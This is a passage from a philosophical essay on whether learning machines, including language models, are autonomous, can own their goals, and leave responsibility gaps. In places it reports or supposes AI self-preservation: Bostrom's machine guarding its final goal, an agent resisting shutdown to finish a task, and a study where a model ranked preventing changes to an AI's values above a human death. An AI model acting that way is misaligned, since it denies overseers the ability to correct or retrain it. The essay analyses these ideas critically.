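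The Wright brothers had shaped every part of the Flyer but lacked the equation that explains its pitching. The designers of a language model have all the equations and can print out every weight, but they cannot learn why the model gave a particular answer just by reading billions of numbers, and there may be no short explanation to find.

Learned behaviour also differs from the Flyer's pitching in its cause. A trained system usually has a habit because something like it scored well in training, whereas the pitching did nothing for the brothers and persisted in spite of them. A handbook chapter by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, also called *Autonomy*, repeats a possibly untrue story about a network that was supposed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of the photographs of enemy tanks had cloudy skies, so the network learned to tell cloudy skies from clear ones. If the story is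 true, the network did what its training rewarded, much as a homing torpedo that hits a noisemaker has found the source of the sound.

Wheeler's other example is harder to explain. Researchers changed photographs of cars in ways too small for a person to see, and a network that had previously recognised cars classified them as something else.

Whether a machine learned its behavior is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can explain it. The Flyer's pitching went unexplained for years, although the aircraft was not capable of learning. Samuel could look up how much weight his program gave a piece, even though the program had learned its weights.

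### What surprise shows

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The engine was a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished.

*Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines* (2013) finds an argument against machine autonomy in Lovelace's remarks. The argument is that machines can do only what people order them to do, so everything they do derives from human orders and they are not autonomous. On this reading, Lovelace could accept that a machine might one day do anything a mind can do, and still insist that it depended on whoever had arranged for it to do so. The essay also notes that this view is convenient, because if no machine is autonomous, a drone is a tool like any other, and its designer or operator is responsible for what it does.

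Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him because he did not calculate carefully enough what they would do. He thought people wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know exactly which orders a machine has received and still not know what they will lead to.

Turing's reply is good if Lovelace meant that machines never do anything unforeseen, but it doesn't show that they can originate anything. The Flyer also did unforeseen things, and nobody credits it with originating them. Turing was surprised because he had done his sums hastily, just as a solar eclipse may astonish someone who has not read the forecast.

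*Thinking And Machines*, a reply to claims that F. H. George made in the journal *Philosophy* in 1957, sets a stricter test. A machine's response must be "incalculable", meaning that somebody has done the calculation, the response is not among the results, and neither chance nor a breakdown explains it. The Flyer rightly fails this test, but so does every digital computer, because anyone can calculate what a computer will do by running the same program with the same inputs on a second one. A computer would fail however well it performed, so the test cannot distinguish an autonomous machine from a simple one.

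The skill of Samuel's program is better evidence of self-direction than its surprising moves. A program that moved at random would surprise its opponents more often and lose. Samuel could not foresee his program's moves because it played better than he did. If he could always have predicted them, he could have played equally well himself. His ignorance resulted from the machine's abilities, as it does for the owners of a robot that waters a whole neighbourhood's gardens.

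Explaining how such a machine works does not make it less skilled. Someone who understood every line of Samuel's program could still lose to it. In an essay for The American Scholar, the sceptic Mark Halpern jokes that "any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology", which is still a fair warning against being too impressed by what one does not understand.

### Wiener against Samuel

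In May 1960, Norbert Wiener, who had co-written the 1943 essay on purposeful machines, published an article in *Science* attacking the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and concluded that these programs had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

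He admitted that the programs could weigh only the factors on their list and were clumsy at the end of a game. With few pieces left, a player has to manoeuvre into position, but the programs mostly used the same strategy throughout.

Wiener's larger worry was that people would understand a machine's actions too late. He accepted that they may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but a machine works so fast that it may have finished before they understand what it did, when criticism is useless. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense their position. An operator can likewise have a working off switch and not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

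Samuel answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", according to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer had specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version in which he named his opponent: "Wiener, to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in."

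Much of this failed to answer Wiener's argument, which did not require machines to have a will. The factory in his example ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner told it to do. Machines could therefore be dangerous, as Wiener argued, even if they have no will, as Samuel claimed.

They did disagree about what a programmer puts in. Samuel had supplied the rules, the features and the method of learning, and the program's skill followed from these and the games it played. But he had not supplied the right weights, because he did not know them, and without them the program would have played badly. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true if it means that the output has causes in the input, but not if it means that the programmer already had the skill.

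Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic, or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines. Wheeler describes a view that avoids this choice, in which people are biological machines whose autonomy depends on mechanisms in their brains. On this view, being mechanical does not rule out having a will, though it does not follow that a checkers program has one.

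Samuel never changed his mind. Wiener himself had written in 1952 that the danger of machines was human stupidity in material form, not "an independent will". In draft comments on that earlier paper, Samuel (1981) judged the conclusion still valid and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

### Boden's three aspects of control

Wiener's point about escaping *completely* effective control allows for degrees of control. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden later distinguished three aspects of control that matter for autonomy, and Wheeler builds on her analysis.

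Boden's first aspect of autonomy is history, or how far an agent's past experience has shaped its behaviour. If two identical learners have different experiences, they may respond differently to the same situation. The second is self-generation, or how far the mechanisms that direct the agent arose within it rather than being designed from outside. Wheeler illustrates this with a simulation of birds in which each bird follows rules to keep clear of its neighbours, stay near them and match their speed. The birds form a flock that holds together around obstacles, although none of the rules mentions a flock. Some chemical reactions also organise themselves, so self-generation is not enough for autonomy.

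The last aspect is reflection, or how far the agent can examine and change its own mechanisms. For example, a woman reflects in this sense when she notices that she interrupts people and trains herself to stop.

On this account, autonomy is a matter of degree, and Wheeler treats the three aspects as the axes of an "autonomy space" in which every machine has a position. The axes have no units, so the scores below are rough judgements.

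| Machine | History | Self-generation | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer of 1903 | None | None | None |
| Sperry's stabiliser | None | None | None |
| Language-model agent | High if training counts, otherwise low | Fairly high | Partial |

The Flyer scores zero on history, one of Boden's aspects of autonomy, because only the Wright brothers learned from its flights. Nobody designed its undulations, but they did not steer it. Sperry's stabiliser also scores zero, even though it could keep an aeroplane level while the pilot stood on the wing. Boden's aspects therefore measure something other than operational autonomy, and a machine can run unattended for years without any of them.

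The agent's score for history depends on whether training counts as experience. If it does, experience has shaped almost everything the agent does. If only what happens after training counts, all copies of the model start out identical and their weights normally stay fixed, so their behavior differs only because of the instructions, conversations and saved notes that each copy receives.

In terms of self-generation, the agent resembles the flock in that nobody designed its inner workings, which formed through a vast number of small adjustments. But an outside measure of error guided every adjustment during training, while the birds had no such guide.

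The agent can also reflect to some extent. It can draft a plan, find a fault in it and rewrite it, or edit the notes it will follow tomorrow. Wheeler thought the best models of reflection came from an older style of AI, in which programs manipulated explicit, language-like rules. An agent that revises a written plan does something similar. However, the agent cannot normally change its own weights, and its account of how it reached an answer may be wrong.

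Wheeler argues that even an agent with high scores on all three axes would not be fully autonomous unless it could also form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. An agent that books travel might learn which airlines cancel flights and improve its own search methods without having a say in whether to book travel. Wheeler adds that it is hard even to explain what would make a life-plan the agent's own.

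### The proofs of 2026

Lovelace's claim that machines originate nothing has become very hard to defend. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers that an internal model produced. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem that the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture was roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

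In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent many years working towards a proof. She complained that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant. But she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal an inconsistency. The new one differed from both the "long code" and the "short code" that specialists already knew. The proof-checking program Lean had verified the result, but Aaronson thought no human had yet understood it.

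About five weeks later, *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) linked to a three-hour lecture by Moshkovitz. She explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new tree-based code gets around the obstacle, but she did not reach the analysis of the proof's soundness. People were beginning to understand what the machine had done only after it had finished, as Wiener had predicted in 1960.

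Some of this year's results do not fit well with the sceptical view that the model only recombined what mathematicians had already written. Quanta Magazine also reported that AI discovered a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had asserted could not exist, so the published literature on that point favoured the wrong answer.

Samuel's principle also fails here. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so in one sense a proof produces nothing that was not already in them. If that ruled out originating a theorem, no human mathematician would have originated one.

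Mathematicians have also begun to take ideas from machines. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson describes a counterexample that people constructed almost entirely by themselves. They were directly inspired by an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

People still chose the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro,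 the company's premium service. The model therefore needed very little guidance once people had given it a problem.

Willison (2026) describes two earlier projects in which people also set the level of ambition. OpenAI picked ten problems on which nobody had made real progress for at least a decade. Anthropic used a model to search for weaknesses in cryptography, and the prompts included the reminder "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

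Within a problem, the model had much more freedom. Nobody told it to construct a code out of trees. Samuel would rightly have called this a subsidiary intention, because the code was a means to the proof that people had asked for. But he also held that a machine derives such intentions by rules its programmer specified, and no programmer specified a rule for inventing that code. In Castelfranchi's terms, the model had enough executive autonomy to invent its own means, but the proofs are not evidence of motivational autonomy.

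### Kind or degree

The best argument that learning makes machines different in kind is that they can succeed in ways their makers could not have worked out beforehand. The Flyer's surprises were faults, and its makers or its pilot had worked out nearly everything it did right. Watt knew how his governor should respond to a change of speed before he built it. But Samuel could not have told his program how to outplay him, and apparently nobody at OpenAI could have described the new code in advance.

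Better theory eventually let engineers predict the Flyer's behaviour, but it could not close this gap in the same way. Anyone who could predict the code in full would already have the key to the proof and would not need the machine to find it. Designers of learning machines therefore have a reason the Wrights never had to want behaviour they cannot specify beforehand.

The best argument that learning makes only a difference of degree starts from the equation for the Flyer's pitch. The pilot moved the canard by *k* times the error, and in a simple autopilot the builder fixes *k*. An autopilot that records how well its corrections work and adjusts *k* to improve them is learning, but it is still recognisably an autopilot. Samuel's program adjusted a short list of such numbers, and a language model's training adjusts billions. In each case, feedback changes something in the machine, and people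 decide what counts as an error. Wiener ranked machines this way, from those with a fixed policy to those whose policy improves with learning, and saw no definite limit to how far the series could go.

Many small steps can still add up to a large difference, as they do when a child grows up. The adjustable autopilot shows that there is no sharp line between machines that learn and machines that do not, but that does not make the Flyer a good model for a machine that is more skilled than its makers. Premise 3 of the comparison argument, that today's machines differ from early ones only in degree, is therefore doubtful as a claim about skill, but much more plausible as a claim about goals. Samuel's program came to play better than he did, but he had set its goal of winning, and it could not have changed that goal, for example to let a child win, however many games it reviewed.

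## Whether a machine's goals can be its own

Samuel's checkers program could not change the goal he had set for it. Philosophers disagree about whether every machine must have this limit. Some think a goal someone has built into a machine can never be the machine's own. Others think a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to judge its goals for itself. The dispute is about self-legislation, so a machine's ability to run unattended does not settle it.

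### What Kant and Frankfurt ask for

Kant's phrase about a will that is a law to itself means that an autonomous person acts on a principle that could serve as a law for every rational being, which is nearly the opposite of doing as one likes. Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology*, quotes a passage in which Kant describes the will as subject to the law only because it can regard itself as the law's author. Gransche explains that a person can take a rule from tradition rather than invent one, as long as they acknowledge it as binding on themselves.

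A travel-booking agent might work out that it could get a cheap fare by holding ten seats under false names and cancelling nine at the last minute. Kant would call its restraint heteronomous if its developers' filter blocked the booking. He would say the same if the agent held back because training had penalised bookings that led to complaints, since that resembles telling the truth to protect one's reputation. To meet Kant's standard, the agent would have to see that airlines would stop offering free cancellation if everyone did this, and refrain for that reason. An observer could not easily confirm that this was its reason, but Kant conceded that nobody can be certain of a person's motives either.

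The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test in 1971, based on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette but want not to act on the craving. She acts on a desire she endorses if she resists, but against her will if she smokes anyway. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but does not care which of them moves it, and he counted animals and very young children as wantons.

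To pass Frankfurt's test, a machine would need something that works like a desire, a way to represent that desire to itself, and a preference about whether to act on it. The preference would also have to affect what the machine did. Adding a second layer of control is not enough. A thermostat might have a second controller that lowers the set-point whenever electricity is expensive, but that controller also follows a rule that someone else chose. Critics found a similar regress in Frankfurt's account of people. If a desire is a person's own because they endorse it, the endorsement must also be their own, which seems to require a further endorsement. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire wholeheartedly, with no doubt left to resolve, and that it does not matter how they came to do so.

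This question already arises with language models. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and writes that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The company also explains its reasons because it wants the model to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning". If the training worked perfectly, the model would have these values and endorse them. On Frankfurt's view, the endorsement would not count for less because it came from training.

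A model's statement that it endorses its values is weak evidence that it does, because training can teach it to say this whether or not it is true. A change in behavior that resulted from the endorsement would be better evidence. For example, a model might notice that it flatters users, judge this to be a fault and stop without any new instruction to do so.

### The case against machines

Gransche argues that a machine is heteronomous because someone constructed it. Its designers' specifications determine what it does, however cleverly it chooses between routes or methods. He accepts that culture, biology and upbringing shape people too, but a person can reject any of these influences, or accept a rule in general and still make an exception. He writes that no robot could judge that all robots should follow a rule and then decline to follow it just now. A car that was autonomous in this sense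 would be useless as a car, because it might refuse to go to Munich if it wanted a day off.

This argument depends mainly on the machine's inability to refuse its rules. If a constructed machine could weigh its rules and reject some of them, Gransche would need another reason to call it heteronomous. Language models do decline some requests, but largely because their developers trained them to, so these refusals are not evidence that a model can reject its developers' rules. Gransche limits his claim to machines that exist or are in development, and leaves aside whether a later one might have a will.

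Stensson and Jansson, who study how people work with technical systems, connect autonomy with a "right to be wrong". In their view, a person has this right because they are accountable and understand the values at stake in real life. An experienced doctor may choose a treatment that turns out badly without acting improperly, because she understood what the patient could lose and can answer for her choice. Nobody thinks an infusion pump has the same right, and if it gives the wrong dose, the hospital sends it for repair.

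This fits the way people talk about professional autonomy, but it makes autonomy partly a status that other people grant. A hospital could announce that its pumps had the right to be wrong without changing anything about the pumps. People can also have goals of their own without being fully accountable for their actions, as when a ten-year-old is determined to become a vet.

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a machine's goals belong to people. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn warning signs that nobody listed for it, and it may set itself goals, such as getting a particular user to call a helpline. But Popa regards these as sub-goals that serve an aim its designers chose. An animal's goals are different, because biologists can explain survival and reproduction without mentioning anyone's plans.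 Even if engineers built artificial organisms that reproduced, Popa argues, the offspring would exist because reproduction suited a research project. She still grants such systems a minimal kind of agency.

Taylor had similarly complained that observers attribute their own purposes to torpedoes. Popa's version is more specific, but it does not distinguish what something is for from what it pursues. A couple may have a second child to keep the first one company, but the second child may have no interest in doing so. Popa is probably right about the mental-health program, because it pursues only what its designers wanted and the means to achieve it. Her argument would be weaker against a machine that had acquired goals its designers never wanted.

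### Could a machine revise its final goal?

Totschnig defends the possibility of self-legislating machines against what he calls the finality argument. He attributes it to Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, among others who write about the long-term risks of AI. They hold that a rational agent judges every option by its final goal, including the option of changing that goal.

In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine's final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Suppose it considers caring about stamps instead. It compares

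E(clips, if it keeps its goal) with E(clips, if it switches to stamps)

where E stands for the expected number. If the machine expects to make a million clips by keeping its goal and a hundred by switching, it keeps its goal. The number of stamps does not enter the comparison, because the machine does not yet care about stamps. In much the same way, a mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her children, even if the pill also guaranteed that she would never regret taking it.

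Totschnig considers two quick replies to the finality argument and concedes that neither is conclusive. The first is that people do change their ultimate goals, as when an activist gives up politics for family life. Defenders of the argument answer that human minds are untidy and never had a single final goal. The second is that an agent that never reconsiders its goal seems unintelligent. Defenders answer that a machine need not share human ideas of good sense.

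His main objection is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, he asks whether a piece of bent wire still counts as a paper clip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. A machine that decided the wire no longer counted would stop well before it had turned the universe into paper clips. More technical wording would not solve this, since even the definition of a metre relies on terms such as "light" and "vacuum", and on theories that scientists may revise. A modern chemist ordered to collect phlogiston, a substance early chemists believed burning released, would have to decide what the order now required.

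Totschnig is right that fixing the wording of a machine's goal does not determine what the machine will do, because the machine can reinterpret the words. He overstates the case when he adds that this reinterpretation amounts to full autonomy for practical purposes, since nobody could predict where it would lead. An executor who has to decide whether "my books" in a will includes an e-reader may surprise the family, but she is still carrying out someone else's wishes.

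He has another argument, which he considers incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He concludes that people need not fear a machine that turns everything into paper clips, but that they cannot hope for an all-powerful servant that stays under their control.

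Totschnig's argument is weakest where it moves from understanding to motivation. An anthropologist can explain why a community fasts without feeling any obligation to fast. A machine might likewise understand why people want reasons for their goals without ever seeking reasons for its own. Bostrom thinks that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and a machine with an excellent knowledge of ethics would be no exception. To rule this out, Totschnig would have to show that recognising a value brings some motivation to act on it. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is true even of people.

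The finality argument also has limits, because it describes an agent that chooses actions only by their expected effect on one fixed goal. Such an agent could still change its goal by accident if it mispredicted the effects of its actions, but that would not be self-legislation. The argument may not apply to language models, because their designers do not write a final goal into them and training may not produce one.

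Totschnig also assumes that an agent with an unchangeable goal cannot be fully autonomous. The mother who refuses the pill is a reason to doubt this, because the fact that she could not bring herself to stop loving her children seems to make the love more clearly hers. A machine that would never give up its final goal might still own that goal, if it endorsed it.

### Acting for reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, are less concerned with where goals come from than with how an agent reasons. They count behaviour as action only if it has two explanations, one by causes and one by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has causes but no reasons. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain what the agent did. Hooker and Kim then argue as follows:

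1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

They support the third step with a version of Kant's test. An agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. An ambulance that uses its siren on routine trips to save time fails this test, because if every ambulance did so, drivers would start to ignore sirens and no time would be saved. The designer cannot get around the test by writing a separate rule for each street and hour, because the reason behind all the rules is still to save time.

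By this standard, a neural network's output is a cause of what a robot does but not a reason for it. An autonomous machine would have to produce reasons, work out what would happen if everyone acted on them, and choose accordingly. Hooker and Kim call building one "an extremely daunting challenge".

In an earlier paper with the same title, Hooker (2018) imagines a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water. Hooker would accept this robot as an agent even if the owner knew its program and could predict everything it did. He thus rejects any link between autonomy and unpredictability, so he does not rely on the use of "autonomous" that the comparison argument attacks.

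The third step is hard to accept. A burglar who breaks into an empty house because he needs money has reasons that explain the burglary, even though his plan depends on most people respecting property. If his reasons were too incoherent to explain it, the burglary would not be an action, and it would be hard to see why anyone should blame him. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a similar objection to Kant in the nineteenth century. Hooker is willing to give up the notion of responsibility, though for a different reason, that agents may never be able to choose otherwise.

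A machine could still act for reasons without being ethical. That would set it apart from the Flyer, but it would not show that the machine's goals were its own. The robot's reason for avoiding water depends on its caring about its joints, and its manufacturer presumably designed it to care. Language models raise a separate difficulty, because their stated reasons may not be the ones that led to their actions.

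### A body to keep going

The philosopher Pim Haselager takes a position between roboticists, who ask whether a machine performs its task independently, and philosophers, who ask whether it can choose its goals. He asks what makes a goal one's own, and suggests that goals belong to a system because it has a body whose stability it must constantly work to maintain.

This idea goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell takes in nutrients and uses them to make its own membrane and the molecules that do the making, and the membrane holds those molecules together. If the process stops for good, the cell falls apart. Varela took this continual self-production as his model of autonomy. Popa refers to the same work when she distinguishes *constitutive* autonomy, which concerns how a system maintains itself, from *behavioural* autonomy, which concerns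 how it acts in its surroundings.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar would fail both Kant's test and Frankfurt's, since it cannot reflect on anything. Yet the sugar is good for the bacterium itself, whatever anyone else wants, because it will die without food. The paper clips in Bostrom's example do nothing comparable for the machine that makes them.

Very little is at stake for a robot vacuum cleaner when its battery runs low, though it may look hungry as it returns to its dock. If it stops under the sofa, its owner can put it on the dock a week later and it will work as before. The owner also has to replace its worn brushes. To have goals of its own in Haselager's sense, a robot would probably have to find its own energy, renew its own parts and break down irreversibly if it failed to do so, and better planning software would not bring it closer to that.

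Most software is even less like the bacterium. A language model's weights are a file that stays intact when no computer is running it, and its developer can keep as many copies as it likes. Someone could program an agent to earn the rent for its own server, which would at least give it something to maintain. But the agent would not make its own parts, and if the money ran out, anyone with a backup could restart it years later. An agent that resisted shutdown to finish a task would also differ from the bacterium, because it would treat its survival as a means to the task.

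Self-maintenance may not be enough for having goals. A candle flame maintains itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks it has goals. Varela's account can exclude the flame because it does not make its own fuel or build a boundary around itself. A hunger striker is a more serious problem, because she is prepared to let her body fail for a cause that is as much her own as any goal could be. Haselager could reply that only a creature with a life to lose can risk it for something. That may explain how creatures first came to have goals, but it does not explain what makes the hunger striker's goal her own, or show that goals can only start with a body.

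### The argument from design

If a machine can't own its goals because a designer shaped them, people might not own theirs either, since genes and upbringing shape what they want. A thought experiment that the philosopher Alfred Mele published in 2006 helps to test this. In a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a human zygote atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to reason well, control himself and act on values he endorses, and he does what Diana intended.

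Mele's zygote argument is roughly this:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. Ernie's zygote does not differ in any way that matters here from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

Mele does not commit to the conclusion. His argument concerns free action, but a similar argument can be made about whether someone's goals are their own. If Diana's design means that Ernie's goals are not his own, and ordinary people do not differ from him in any relevant way, then their goals are not their own either.

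Anyone who denies that machines can have goals of their own, but accepts that people can, has to find a difference between Ernie and everyone else. The obvious difference is that Diana had a plan for Ernie, whereas evolution had no plan for anybody. But if lightning had struck a swamp and assembled the same zygote by chance, the resulting man would think and act just as Ernie does, and it would be odd if he owned his goals and Ernie did not. Parents also make plans for their children. If a tennis coach raises his daughter to be a champion and she grows up to love the game, most people would want to know whether she could give it up if it came to seem pointless. Gransche's emphasis on the power to reject a rule leads to the same question, and Ernie has that power as much as anyone.

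Other philosophers reject the first premise. They say that Ernie is free and responsible because he has every ability that an ordinary responsible adult has. On this view, a machine could also own its goals despite having a designer. But the view also implies that Diana could fill the world with people who freely did exactly what she had planned, which strikes many people as impossible. Those who accept the whole argument avoid this implication, but they cannot use design to distinguish machines from people, because in a deterministic universe people would not own their goals either.

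The fact that a machine was designed is therefore a poor reason to deny that its goals are its own. The control that developers keep afterwards is a better reason. Diana leaves Ernie alone once she has made him, but a developer can retrain a model and give it different values. Anthropic asks its models not to undermine people's ability to correct them, because training may have left them with harmful values that nobody has noticed. That is a sensible precaution, but it lets people make the final decision about the model's goals. Such a model would be heteronomous in that respect even if it reasoned as well as Ernie.

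### Do language models have stable preferences?

A machine's goals can be its own only if it has goals, and researchers have begun to test whether language models do. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, reported that larger models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes. Their preferences were less often circular, as when a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. But the models only had to state a preference, and their choices had no consequences.

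Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models repeatedly chose which of two questions to answer, drawn from a set of 200. Of these, 180 came from Quora. For the other 20, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then devised questions that would prompt similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all other kinds. A model would typically choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite about 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and they were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a tedious job, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one.

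Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because the aims of training do not easily explain them. If that is right, it counts against Popa's view that a machine's goals all come from people. But a preference does not become the machine's own just because nobody designed it. Nobody designed the Flyer's undulations either, and they were not a goal of the aircraft. "Leisure" may also be a misleading word for a tendency to choose questions that call for the kind of text a model produces most readily.

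*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the setting changes. Five models chose between every pair of 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a certain region, receiving a sum of money or preventing an AI's shutdown. They chose with no setting, and also while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but on average about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The researchers also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, and for a typical pair the highest rate across settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given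 region for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none when it had no setting.

Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the setting changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted. People also write differently for a teacher than for strangers online, so some variation is compatible with settled values. But a principle in Kant's sense should not depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a video script.

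In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test. A model that prefers one outcome to another should keep that preference when the preferred outcome is made better. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. On average, the models' choices were consistent with the full order in only 59.5% of cases, although the models nearly always picked the better version when shown two side by side. A single small reversal counted as a failure, so the figure may overstate the models' inconsistency. Letting a model reason first often helped. It raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, which was higher than the largest GPT-5.4 model's score without reasoning.

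Stable preferences would show that a model's choices reflect something about the model as well as the wording of the question. Without some stability, the model would have no preferences to endorse or revise. But stability would not show that the preferences were its own, since a thermostat also holds steadily to a temperature that someone else set. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers used further training to give a model a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched their target.

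A model would give better evidence of self-legislation if it came to reject a goal its training had rewarded, gave coherent reasons that actually guided its later behavior, and kept to its decision when nobody had asked about it. None of these experiments tested for this, and a developer who found such a model would have good reason to retrain it.

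## Whether losing control excuses the operator

No machine has clearly shown that its goals are its own, so when a machine causes harm, people look for a person to hold responsible. Suppose a robotaxi swerves and hits a cyclist. The passenger was reading, the fleet company's staff were watching other cars, and the engineers had never heard of the street. All of them may truthfully say that they neither controlled nor foresaw the swerve, and some philosophers think this can excuse them all.

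### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines. A maker's manual lists what a device will do, and this gives the operator control over it. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement:

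1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, in response to people and places its maker never saw.
3. So its maker cannot foresee or control what it does.
4. Its operator cannot either, because no manual lists what it will do, and it may work too fast or have too much information for anyone to supervise it.
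5. So it does some harms for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts in a ninety-floor office tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the lifts should learn to wait there when idle, and they should unlearn this once the conference ends. Suppose they leave an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The maker may be able to prove that the lifts will approach the best average waiting time in the long run, but not that they will collect a particular passenger on a particular day. Because the lifts learn by trial and error, Matthias regards their mistakes as part of how they work, not as a defect. He doesn't expect people to give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

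Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm, even when no learning machine is involved. His example is a NASA technician who steers a Mars rover by radio, with a long signal delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. In such cases, he thinks, society bears the cost. He therefore needs to show that learning makes them more common or harder to accept. In a footnote, he also concedes that the maker of the lifts might be responsible for *selling* them without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point".

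### Sparrow's three suspects

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The AI has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and the aircraft has not malfunctioned. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial.

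The programmers would be responsible if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices they never encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks this is fair for existing weapons but would be unfair if a weapon really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence its choice but not determine it.

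Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer, and suffer in a way that would make people feel they had done it a serious wrong if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition. If one did, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

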